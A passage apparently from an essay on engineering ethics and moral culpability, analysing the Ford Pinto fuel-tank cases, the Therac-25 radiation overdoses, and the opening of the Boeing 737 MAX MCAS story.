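Combining the members, the smooth housing, the better bumper and the extra space would have cost Ford $15.30 and made the tank safe when a full-sized car hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, the executive who had run the crash tests, testified that Ford's top managers knew the results and went ahead to save money.

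In April 1971, when the Pinto was already on sale, managers met to discuss how to comply with the coming federal rules. Their engineers' report, which became Exhibit 125 at the trial, put the cost of flak suits or a bladder at $4 to $8 a car. It recommended waiting until 1976 to fit them to any Ford model, partly because further tests might show that added structure was enough. The court's opinion gives the saving from waiting as $20.9 million in one place and $10.9 million in another. The passages it quotes compare engineering costs and don't mention injuries. Ford built the Pinto that burned in 1972 six months after that meeting, when it knew more than it had when it approved the design.

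### The Grush and Saunby memorandum

The famous calculation came later, in 1973, when two Ford analysts, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, estimated the costs and benefits of a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks. *Ford Pinto* (2006), an article on Engineering.com, reproduces their figures.

| Item | Number | Value each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
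| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying vehicles** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The costs were nearly three times the benefits, so Grush and Saunby concluded that the rule wasn't worth adopting.

The 12.5 million vehicles in Ford's document were cars and light trucks from all manufacturers; Ford made only about three million Pintos in ten years. The $11 was for parts to stop fuel leaking in rollovers. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, examined the document in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to the trade magazine WardsAuto, he found that Ford had prepared it for regulators, not to estimate what it would have to pay victims. The document didn't deal with rear-end collisions, and it was written in 1973, after the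 car in the California lawsuit had burned.

Ford took the $200,000 figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which had published it in 1972. Most of it represented the victim's lost earnings. But it was a poor measure of what safety is worth. Economists now usually ask how much people will pay, or accept, for a small change in their own risk. If a worker takes a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for another $500 a year, 10,000 such workers receive $5 million between them for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. In *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, Viscusi (2000) put most estimates between $3 million and $9 million, and faulted Ford for using far too low a figure.

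His correction would have reversed the result. With the other entries unchanged, the rule's benefits equal its costs when each death is valued at about $690,000. Prices almost quadrupled between 1973 and 2000, so Viscusi's range comes to roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million in 1973 money. Even at the low end, the rule was worth adopting, though that end is less certain because people were poorer in 1973 and would probably have paid less for safety. Still, analysts can calculate honestly, use the regulator's own figures and reach the wrong conclusion.

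### A verdict in California and an acquittal in Indiana

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A faulty carburettor float caused the car to stall, and it stopped in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour before hitting it, and the Pinto filled with flames. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with burns over his whole body and lost parts of several fingers and an ear.

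In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge thought the punitive award excessive, at 44 times the compensation, and reduced it to $3.5 million, less than 0.5% of Ford's 1976 profit. The Court of Appeal upheld both the verdict and the reduction in 1981.

California allowed punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. Ford argued that malice meant an intention to harm a particular person, as in assault or libel, and that nobody at the company had wanted to burn Grimshaw. The court held that conscious disregard of other people's safety was enough. A manufacturer showed such disregard if it was aware of the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Tamura reasoned that compensation alone might not deter a manufacturer, which could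 find it cheaper to pay victims than to correct the defect.

Ford also objected that the trial judge had told jurors to consider conscious disregard of "possible" results. It argued that almost any design decision would then count as malicious, since a safer design is nearly always possible. The court agreed that "probable" would have been more accurate, but let the verdict stand because the plaintiffs had argued that the crash tests made injury virtually certain, not merely possible. Conscious disregard is close to recklessness, so the court did not have to decide whether being sure that *some* Pinto owner would burn amounted to knowledge.

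The jurors never saw the Grush and Saunby memorandum, because the judge excluded it, but they did hear Copp testify that Ford balanced life and limb against savings and profits. The appeal court treated Ford's "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits" as a sign of callousness.

The second trial followed a crash near Elkhart, Indiana, on August 10, 1978. A speeding van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind and killed Judy Ann Ulrich, her sister Lynn Marie and their cousin Donna. The local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, for which the company faced a fine of only $30,000. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980 after about two months of evidence and several days of deliberation. Epstein describes the trial in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* and argues that it should never have taken place.

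The two juries heard different evidence. The Indiana judge excluded Ford's tests on earlier Pintos because the 1973 design was different, so the prosecution lost the evidence that had hurt Ford most in California. It also had trouble proving that the design caused the deaths. The prosecutor said the van had been going only about 15 miles per hour faster than the Pinto, but a hospital orderly testified that Judy Ann told him before she died that they had stopped on the highway to pick up a fuel cap. If so, the van hit a stationary car at close to full speed, and a better tank might not have saved anyone. Grimshaw's lawyers, by contrast, could point to fixes that would probably have worked at the speed the Galaxie was going.

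The standards of proof differed too. Grimshaw had to show only that malice was more likely than not, though Ford had argued unsuccessfully for a stricter standard. The Indiana prosecutor had to prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence can show that a company more likely than not disregarded a danger and still leave reasonable doubt, so the verdicts would be compatible even if both juries had heard the same evidence about the same crash.

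Epstein thinks the prosecution was wrong in principle. Under civil law, manufacturers must weigh the cost of precautions against the harm they would prevent, as in Learned Hand's formula, and may leave some foreseen accidents unprevented. He argues that it would be unfair to convict a company of homicide for doing what civil courts require. He thinks the prosecution needed to show that Ford's own officials believed the car was unreasonably dangerous, and that an honest mistake in their calculations should not count against them.

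The unfairness would be real if the calculation were the whole case. But Epstein's remedy lets the designer judge her own excuse, and recklessness doesn't depend on whether she thought the risk justified. An engineer who thinks $8 is too much to pay for a child's safety may be honestly mistaken and still be reckless.

### What survives of the story

The popular version of the story began with *Pinto Madness* (1977), a Mother Jones investigation that attributed at least 500 deaths to Pinto fires and presented the memorandum's figures as Ford's reason for leaving the tank unprotected. NHTSA could link 27 deaths to Pinto fires after rear impacts. Anderson gives the same figure in *Road Kill*, a newspaper profile of one of Grimshaw's lawyers.

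Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall safety record was ordinary. In 1975 and 1976 it made up about 1.9 percent of American cars and accounted for about 1.9 percent of fatal accidents involving a fire. Its total death rate was similar to those of several competing small cars and lower than the Volkswagen Beetle's. Its tank position, behind the axle, was also common. Ford's lawyers told the Indiana jury that more than 90 percent of American cars had the tank there, and Harold MacDonald, the Pinto's chief engineer, testified that he preferred that position because it kept fuel away from the passengers.

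Schwartz accepted that the Pinto did somewhat worse than other small cars in the narrower category of fatal fires after rear-end collisions, the danger that the crash tests had revealed. The Californian evidence about crush space and bolt heads also rebuts the defence that everyone put the tank in the same place, because a location that is reasonable in a long car with a strong bumper can be dangerous in a short car without one. Ford knew that the tank leaked at about 20 miles per hour, had prices for several remedies, and chose to wait for a federal rule before paying for them. That charge does not depend on the memorandum or the inflated death toll.

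The evidence that Ford compared the cost of an immediate repair with the cost of the same repair later is stronger than the evidence that it calculated how many Pinto drivers would burn and decided to let them, so the second accusation is unfair. Comparing only repair costs was arguably worse, since a manager who had to enter a number for deaths would at least have had to think about them.

### Do jurors punish the calculation?

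Other carmakers faced the same hostility. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jury did so partly because a GM engineer had weighed the cost of design changes against the value of lives. Chrysler lost a $250 million verdict after a six-year-old, Sergio Jimenez, fell to his death from a minivan whose rear door had opened. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 in tooling and 50 cents per van.

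In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for the risk analysis itself. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service written accounts of a car accident in which the company had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions the company had done no risk analysis. In others it had done one, and the value it placed on a life varied. Some participants read that it had used a low figure of around $200,000, as Ford and General Motors had. Others read that it had followed NHTSA's own procedure and used the government's figure of $3 million.

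Viscusi reports that participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done the analysis, even when the analysis was sound and showed that the improvement cost more than it was worth. They were also somewhat more likely to punish the company that valued a life at $3 million than the one that valued it at $200,000, and they awarded larger sums against it. He suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor, a number people start from when they have no other guide, and that participants wanted to exceed it to send the company a message.

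That reaction has some logic. If a company already counts each death as a $3 million loss and still declines a repair, a smaller penalty won't persuade it to make the repair. In Viscusi's view, the participants were wrong to want it to, since the company had struck the balance that regulators ask for.

Survey respondents, unlike jurors, don't hear a defence lawyer explain the figures or deliberate with eleven other people. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) reports two further experiments in which the size of awards depended on how the company presented its analysis, though participants still punished it for balancing risk against cost. They also failed to follow model instructions designed to produce efficient awards. A related study, *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi, 2000), found that state judges made fewer errors than lay people. The Pinto case itself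 may have influenced the results. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thought the findings unsurprising after the outcry over Ford's refusal to spend $11 on each Pinto. He was repeating the popular version of the story, which many of the participants had probably heard too.

Real verdicts are harder to interpret. Viscusi thinks the Chrysler jurors weighed 50 cents against the death of a child they could picture, when they should have compared the total cost with the expected number of lives saved. But that comparison may not have helped Chrysler. Fitting the latch to a million vans would have cost $600,000, so if a life is valued at $5 million, saving one person would have justified the expense. Chrysler's better argument was that the old latch posed no significant risk.

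If companies expect juries to punish them for analyzing risks, they have a reason to stop doing it. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that this happened at General Motors. In 2014 the company paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that investigators had linked to 13 deaths. A 315-page report on the failure mentioned no safety study of the switch. It described meetings at which managers nodded in agreement that something should be done and then did nothing, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi has no direct evidence that the earlier verdicts caused this, and managers have other reasons for avoiding bad news. But the incentive he describes is real, and designers can benefit from deliberately not learning about the risks of what they build.

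### Which costs, whose costs, and who knew

Simons, who devised the tunnel example, argues that going ahead after a cost-benefit analysis is not culpable in itself. Agatha may dig her tunnel even though she expects five deaths, and writing that number down doesn't make her conduct worse. A rival who exposes his workers to the same danger without estimating it shows them less concern. The analysis is good evidence that a company knew about a risk, but its existence doesn't settle whether the risk was justified.

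A cost-benefit analysis might be blameworthy because of what it counts. A company can compare the price of a repair with the harm to everyone affected, to decide whether the repair is worth making, or only with expected lawsuits and lost sales, to decide whether injuries are bad for business. The answers can differ widely, because many victims never sue, and courts usually award less for the death of a poor person than for that of a rich one. In the Chrysler case, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused the company of making the second calculation. The notorious Grush and Saunby memorandum used the first method, but set the value of a life too low. Exhibit 125, at least as the court quotes it, counted only money.

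A rough calculation for the Pinto shows how much the result depends on the value assigned to a life. By 1977 there were about two million Pintos on the road and 27 known deaths, or one for every 74,000 cars. At $200,000 per death, preventing them all was worth $2.70 a car, less than any flak suit or bladder would have cost. At Viscusi's midpoint of $5 million, or about $1.3 million in 1973 money, it was worth about $17 a car, more than the cost of the bladder and slightly more than the $15.30 package. The estimate leaves out burn survivors and deaths after 1977, and assumes that the repair always worked. It suggests that Ford should have fitted the bladder, but by a much smaller margin than the legend implies. If there had been 500 deaths, the same repair would have been worth more than $300 a car at the higher value of a life.

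Even a correct total doesn't show who pays and who gets hurt. The buyer of a Pinto saved a few dollars and took most of the risk, which is fairer than a company keeping the savings while strangers bear the risk. But Richard Grimshaw was a child riding as a passenger, and he had no say in the purchase. He could have accepted a small risk as reasonable in exchange for cheap cars in general, but a risk that $8 would have removed would be much harder to justify to him.

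Buyers can make that bargain for themselves only if they know about it. Viscusi's case for letting markets set the level of safety assumes informed customers, and he expects companies to neglect some worthwhile improvements when customers are uninformed. A customer in 1971 could see the $2,000 price but not the bolt heads. If Ford had published the crash tests and offered the bladder as an $8 option, a driver who declined it would have had a weak complaint, though her passengers would have had a stronger one. Ford couldn't have listed all the thousands of compromises in a car's design, but it could have disclosed one that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, that cost little to correct and that no customer would discover before a crash.

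Viscusi wants the law to protect companies that analyse risks, so that they aren't punished for doing the analysis. Jurors should certainly hear that such analysis is normal and that a company may decline some precautions. But a rule that kept the documents from them altogether would go too far. It would hide a report like Exhibit 125 as well as a careful study, and jurors couldn't tell which kind the company had relied on.

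## The Therac-25 radiation machine: failures the designers did not see

When they released the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, its engineers had seen no warning comparable to the fuel leaks in Ford's crash tests of the Pinto. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Investigators traced three of these to two programming mistakes that nobody at the company seems to have known about beforehand. In law, someone who never notices a risk can be negligent but not reckless, and philosophers disagree about whether she deserves any blame.

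Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could learn little about how the manufacturer had developed its software, so any judgement of individual engineers has to be tentative.

### A machine that relied on its software

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam strong enough to destroy a tumour. For tumours near the skin, the electrons went straight into the patient. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target and produced X-rays, which passed through a filter that made their intensity even. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than electron treatment did.

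A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. One position held magnets that spread the electrons to a safe concentration, another held the X-ray target and filter, and a third held a mirror that used ordinary light to show the operator where the beam would fall. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a beam of X-ray strength could reach the patient with nothing to spread or weaken it.

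Older machines guarded against this with interlocks, electrical or mechanical devices that stop the beam unless everything is in place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had kept them on its earlier Therac-20, where the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks. Its reasons are uncertain, but Leveson and Turner observe that other companies were dropping hardware interlocks to save money or because they trusted software more.

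One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts from an older machine and leaving little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and wrote that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis." It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at one in 250 million, but did not justify either number.

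Nobody could have established such figures by testing. As with the ski lifts, if each treatment carries a risk p, the chance of n treatments without a failure falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. If the one in 250 million is a chance per treatment, confirming it with 95 percent confidence would take about 750 million treatments in a row without a failure. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her later textbook, the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone. She thinks AECL confused reliability with safety, though a program that rarely fails can still kill someone when it does.

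### The editing fault and the counter fault

The program ran several tasks at once that shared data in memory. One task set the strength of the beam from the operator's prescription, and another moved the turntable. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but because of a misplaced instruction it stopped checking after the first of several short delays.

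Most treatments used X-rays, so operators sometimes typed "x" out of habit when they meant "e" for electrons. A quick operator could move the cursor up, correct the letter and return to the bottom within the eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. The screen then showed electrons and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The program didn't check whether the turntable position matched the beam settings. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which tasks reach shared data. Fast, experienced operators were more likely to trigger it.

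The counter fault was simpler. During the setup for a treatment, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position unless the counter was at zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position, could start the beam with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place. AECL repaired the fault by storing a fixed nonzero number instead of counting.

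The editing fault that killed two Therac-25 patients in Texas was also present in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began practising on it. He found that the students were triggering the fault by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits had shut off the beam each time, so the fault only blew fuses.

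### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. The doses below are later estimates.

| Date | Place | Dose in rads | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Loss of a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer in November |
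| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; death after five months |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Brain damage; death after three weeks |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Chest burns; death in April from complications |

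After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it couldn't. Nobody at the company investigated the accident at the time, though the patient sued in November 1985. AECL's quality assurance manager later said the company first heard of the injury in March 1986, but Leveson and Turner think some of its administrators must have known sooner.

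In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". Interruptions were common, and the operator could clear one by pressing a single key, so she tried four more times. AECL sent an engineer but couldn't reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, found weaknesses in the switches, and corrected them. It told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, while admitting to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Leveson suspects that the company multiplied the failure probability of a switch, typically 1 in 100,000, by those of other safeguards, which would leave out the software.

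The Hamilton clinic's consultant recommended an independent device to check the turntable, and Canadian regulators and the clinic's lawyer later asked for one. AECL didn't install one. The regulators also wanted the machine to shut down completely after certain dose errors. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could restart it from five to three.

The first Yakima patient developed a striped burn, and staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When the hospital wrote to AECL, a support supervisor replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later said the staff had ruled out a malfunction partly because of the claimed 100,000-fold improvement.

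In Tyler the machine displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The beam had been so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, said that an overdose was impossible and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they also told him that the company knew of no other overexposures. The clinic had the wiring checked, found nothing wrong and resumed treatment on April 7.

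Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake and another patient was burned. Hager and the operator practised until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could reproduce it only after he explained how fast they typed. The company told hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. Its letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and the FDA ordered the company to write again. While AECL and the FDA were still exchanging repair plans, the counter fault injured the second Yakima patient. In February 1987, on the regulators' instructions, AECL advised hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. It then added an independent circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse, and the turntable device that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in September 1985.

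### From negligence towards recklessness

AECL removed many of the hardware interlocks and also left software errors out of its safety analysis. A careful company might remove interlocks after examining the software replacing them, or leave the software unexamined because the interlocks remain. Doing both looks negligent, even without any accident. But if AECL honestly believed its probability estimates, it was not aware of a substantial risk, so it was not reckless as the Model Penal Code defines the term.

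The belief that the machine couldn't overdose anyone became harder to hold as reports arrived. Suppose an engineer begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it can't, and thinks a burn like the one in Marietta is a hundred times more likely if it can. One report reduces the odds to 10 to 1. A second, independent report reverses them, to 10 to 1 that the machine *can* overdose people, and a third raises them to 1,000 to 1. When AECL answered Yakima's letter in February 1986, it had a lawsuit from Marietta, an unexplained overdose in Hamilton and the letter itself. Even a very confident engineer should have suspected the machine by then.

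This calculation pools reports that may have reached different people. The supervisor who wrote to Yakima may never have heard about Hamilton. The same difficulty would arise at Boeing. Fleischman and Crawford find disconcerting similarities between the 737 MAX and the Therac-25, including in how the companies responded to accidents. But anyone at AECL who knew about Hamilton and still called an overdose impossible was either disregarding a risk or refusing to look at it, which is close to wilful blindness.

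After April 1986, AECL knew that its software could kill, but continuing to supply and support the machine was reckless only if the risk was unjustified. Cancer patients needed treatment, and even in February 1987 the FDA allowed exceptions when a patient's need outweighed the danger. Hospitals could have made that judgement for each patient if they had known the facts, but AECL's letter about taping a key did not give them those facts. The company's long delay in adding independent hardware is harder to excuse. Its own quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the last overdose if the company had installed them. The Marietta and Yakima lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the company's state of mind.

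### Must blame trace back to a knowing wrong?

Someone who doesn't notice a risk may still be at fault for not noticing it. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), argued that such ignorance is much rarer than we suppose.

Zimmerman holds that an engineer who releases dangerous software without realising that this is wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. People can't choose at will what to notice or believe, so her ignorance can be her fault only because of something she did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping a test. But she may not have realised that skipping the test was wrong either, and then we have to ask whether that ignorance was her fault. We can blame her only if this chain leads back to something she did while believing it was wrong.

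Gideon Rosen reached a similar view in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). Building on it in later work, he doubts that we can ever be confident that a particular person is blameworthy, because people often persuade themselves that what they are about to do is acceptable. An observer can rarely tell such a person from one who acts while fully believing she is doing wrong.

Whoever prepared AECL's 1983 analysis might escape blame on this argument. He may have thought it reasonable to leave out software errors because testing had removed most of them and, as he wrote in the analysis, programs don't wear out. Even if he should have known better, he would be to blame only if he had knowingly neglected to learn earlier. He may never have done so, since many engineers of the time trusted software in the same way.

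The denial at Tyler in March 1986 is a better candidate for the knowing wrong that Zimmerman requires. It qualifies if one of the people who told Hager that there had been no other overexposures knew about Hamilton and knew that concealing it was wrong. The patient who died in May might have lived if the clinic had heard the truth, so part of the blame for his death could trace back to that conversation.

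Zimmerman's standard is more lenient than the law's. Legally, a person can be reckless without thinking it wrong to take the risk. On Zimmerman's view, a manager who saw that patients might die but sincerely believed that meeting a deadline justified the risk would be blameless, unless his bad values resulted from something he had earlier done knowing it was wrong. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the argument. Zimmerman and Rosen accept that it conflicts with ordinary judgements and think those judgements should change.

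Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan avoid this consequence. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse, they argue that people are culpable when they choose to impose a risk they are aware of for reasons that don't justify it. They reject negligence entirely as a ground of culpability. In one of their examples, two parents are running a bath for their small child when dinner guests arrive. The parents go down to greet the guests and forget the bath, and the child drowns. While they are talking to the guests, they aren't thinking of the danger, so they have no choice to make about it.

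Alexander and Ferzan also attack the reasonable person standard. An observer who knew everything would never have released the Therac-25, but one with exactly the designers' beliefs would have released it, as they did. The reasonable person must therefore know more than the designers but less than everything, and Alexander and Ferzan see no principled way to decide how much more.

The reasonable-person standard seems less arbitrary for engineers than for distracted parents, because a reasonable designer is one who knows the practice of her trade. AECL's own Therac-20 had independent protective circuits, and basic rules of engineering forbid a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Alexander and Ferzan could agree that the design was bad but reply that this doesn't show the designers deserve blame.

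However, their account has an awkward result here because it measures culpability by the risk as the agent saw it. An engineer who honestly put the danger at one in 100 billion would deserve almost no blame, while a more careful colleague who estimated one in 10,000 and released the same machine would deserve a great deal. Overconfidence, which was among the worst faults in the design of the Therac-25, would therefore reduce an engineer's blame.

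### Blame for what a person could have noticed

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith described a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. Smith called this earlier failure a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant when she later needs to know. She agreed that the doctor may be at fault for not reading. But he meant well when he turned on the oxygen, and it is hard to say why that act should add to his blame. If it adds nothing, a doctor who skipped the same journals but never treated a premature baby is equally culpable.

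On Smith's account, AECL's benighting acts matter more than the deaths. The company left software out of its analysis, kept poor records of its design and didn't follow up Still's call. An equally careless rival whose customers all typed slowly would be just as blameworthy, though luckier. The account also fits designers well because their benighting acts are often documented, whereas we can only guess what the parents in the bath example were thinking. But it requires the earlier failure to be culpable, so it can't by itself answer Zimmerman, who would ask whether AECL knew its record-keeping was wrong.

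H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, argued that people can be to blame for risks they did not notice. In a 1961 essay on negligence and criminal responsibility, he imagined a workman who throws slates from a roof into a busy street without looking to see who is below. The workman's failure to think does not excuse him, because he could have thought. Hart proposed two questions: did the person fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and could *this* person, with his own capacities, have taken them? If the answer to both is yes, he is to blame. Courts that skip the second question punish people for being unable to do better.

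Hart's test gives different results for the programmer and the company. The programmer may not have been capable of finding the two faults. Leveson considers the software so complicated that standard testing would probably have missed both, and we know nothing about his training. AECL had the capacity to fit interlocks, as it had done before, and to look for software faults sooner, but did neither. It reproduced the editing fault within days of Hager's explanation, and found the counter fault soon after it stopped examining only the hardware.

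The legal theorist Michael Moore came to accept that people who fail to use a capacity they have deserve some blame, but only a little. *Reluctant Pluralist* (Simons 2015) explains that Moore contrasted them with deliberate wrongdoers, who "are not even trying to get it right". Simons replies that some inadvertent people aren't trying either. He calls these people culpably indifferent and distinguishes them from people who make a good-faith effort but fail through lack of skill or judgement. AECL's engineers did try after the Hamilton accident, when they simulated faults in the switches and corrected the ones they found. But two months after the burn at Yakima, the company replied with a list of reasons without investigating. AECL's conduct grew worse between the two accidents, even if no one there ever consciously thought that the next patient might die.

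George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) locates the fault in the person's character. Sher criticises the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are conscious of at the time. In one of his examples, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there and forgets the dog. Sher thinks she is responsible if she had evidence of the danger, fell below a standard that applied to her, and did so because of the attitudes and traits that make her who she is. AECL's engineers had evidence in the form of burned patients, and they overlooked it because trusting computers was part of how they worked.

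According to Simons, Moore had already argued that carelessness can come from awkwardness or stupidity as easily as from indifference. This is a difficulty for views like Sher's, which risk blaming a slow engineer for her slowness. Hart can excuse her because he asks what she was able to do.

A middle position fits the Therac-25 better than any of these. Albuquerque thinks blame requires awareness of risk, but his requirement is weaker than Alexander and Ferzan's might be. The agent must have some belief about the *general* risk of her conduct, though she need not be thinking about it explicitly, and she must be disposed to believe in the *specific* risk, based on her other beliefs and perceptions. He would excuse someone who knows that she may be missing something but has no idea that this could hurt anyone. A person assessing the safety of a radiation machine doesn't have that excuse.

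AECL's 1983 analysis mentions "residual software errors" only to exclude them. Whoever wrote it didn't know about the editing fault or the counter fault, but knew that programs may contain faults and that this program controlled a lethal beam. They could easily have asked what would happen if a fault involved the turntable. The puzzle about unnoticed risks therefore applies to the two mistakes in the code, and perhaps to the man who made them, but much less to the decision to rely on that code alone to protect patients from the beam.

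### Bugs as an excuse

The general awareness that makes AECL's designers blameworthy can also sound like a defence, because if everyone knows that software has bugs, it may seem unfair to blame a company for having some. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named this attitude as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates her point that developers may shrug off responsibility by suggesting that errors are unavoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, she was concerned with whether people answer for what they build, not with who must pay for the damage.

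Leveson and Turner write that there is "always another software bug", and they criticise AECL for acting as though each repair had removed the last one. If they are right, it would be unfair to blame a programmer merely because a large program contains a mistake. But a bridge engineer who knows that steel contains flaws is still responsible for designing a bridge that won't collapse when one beam cracks. *Therac-25*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, likewise says that the prevalence of programming problems doesn't excuse overconfidence, unclear error messages or poor testing.

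A designer therefore owes patients protection against faults she can't identify. Suppose that software would fire a dangerous beam once in 100,000 treatments, and that a separate circuit would fail to stop it one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a patient would receive an overdose once in 100 million treatments. Nobody could show by testing that the software alone was that safe, but a few thousand trials would be enough to test the circuit. An interlock was evidently affordable too, since a clinic in Vancouver had added one to its own Therac-25, though AECL described it as redundant.

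A designer who expects failures also has to make them visible. The Therac-25 could report an underdose while delivering an enormous overdose, and it kept no adequate record of what the program had done. Operators saw so many harmless error messages, up to 40 dose-rate faults on some days at one clinic, that they learned to ignore them. A company that expects bugs should expect to first learn of one through a strange complaint from a customer. AECL, the manufacturer, relied on something like two incompatible claims: that it knew there were bugs, and that the machine could not have burned a patient.

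Independent protection isn't always available. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use, so one bad program may disable both a device and its safeguard. A designer who can't add a reliable backup has to count unknown faults as part of the risk when deciding whether to build at all, and tell users that she has done so. The Therac-25's designers had an easier choice. After the final repairs, Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain every dangerous software fault was gone but was confident the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. AECL could have built a machine in 1982 that justified the same statement.

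## The Boeing 737 MAX: a forecast of crashes and knowledge divided among many people

When Boeing's engineers added new flight-control software to the 737 MAX, they relied on the pilots as a separate safeguard, whereas AECL had relied almost entirely on software to protect patients from the Therac-25's beam. A false sensor reading could make Boeing's software push the plane's nose down, and Boeing expected the crew to notice and stop it. On October 29, 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 could not stop it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Between the two crashes, analysts at the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated how many more crashes there would be.

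Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its conclusions are therefore one party's, but it draws on Boeing and FAA documents and on interviews with people who had run the programme.

### How MCAS became more powerful

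In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The old engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust now tended to pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre the control column also went slack where FAA rules required smooth resistance.

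Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it turned to software. When the angle of attack rose too high, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

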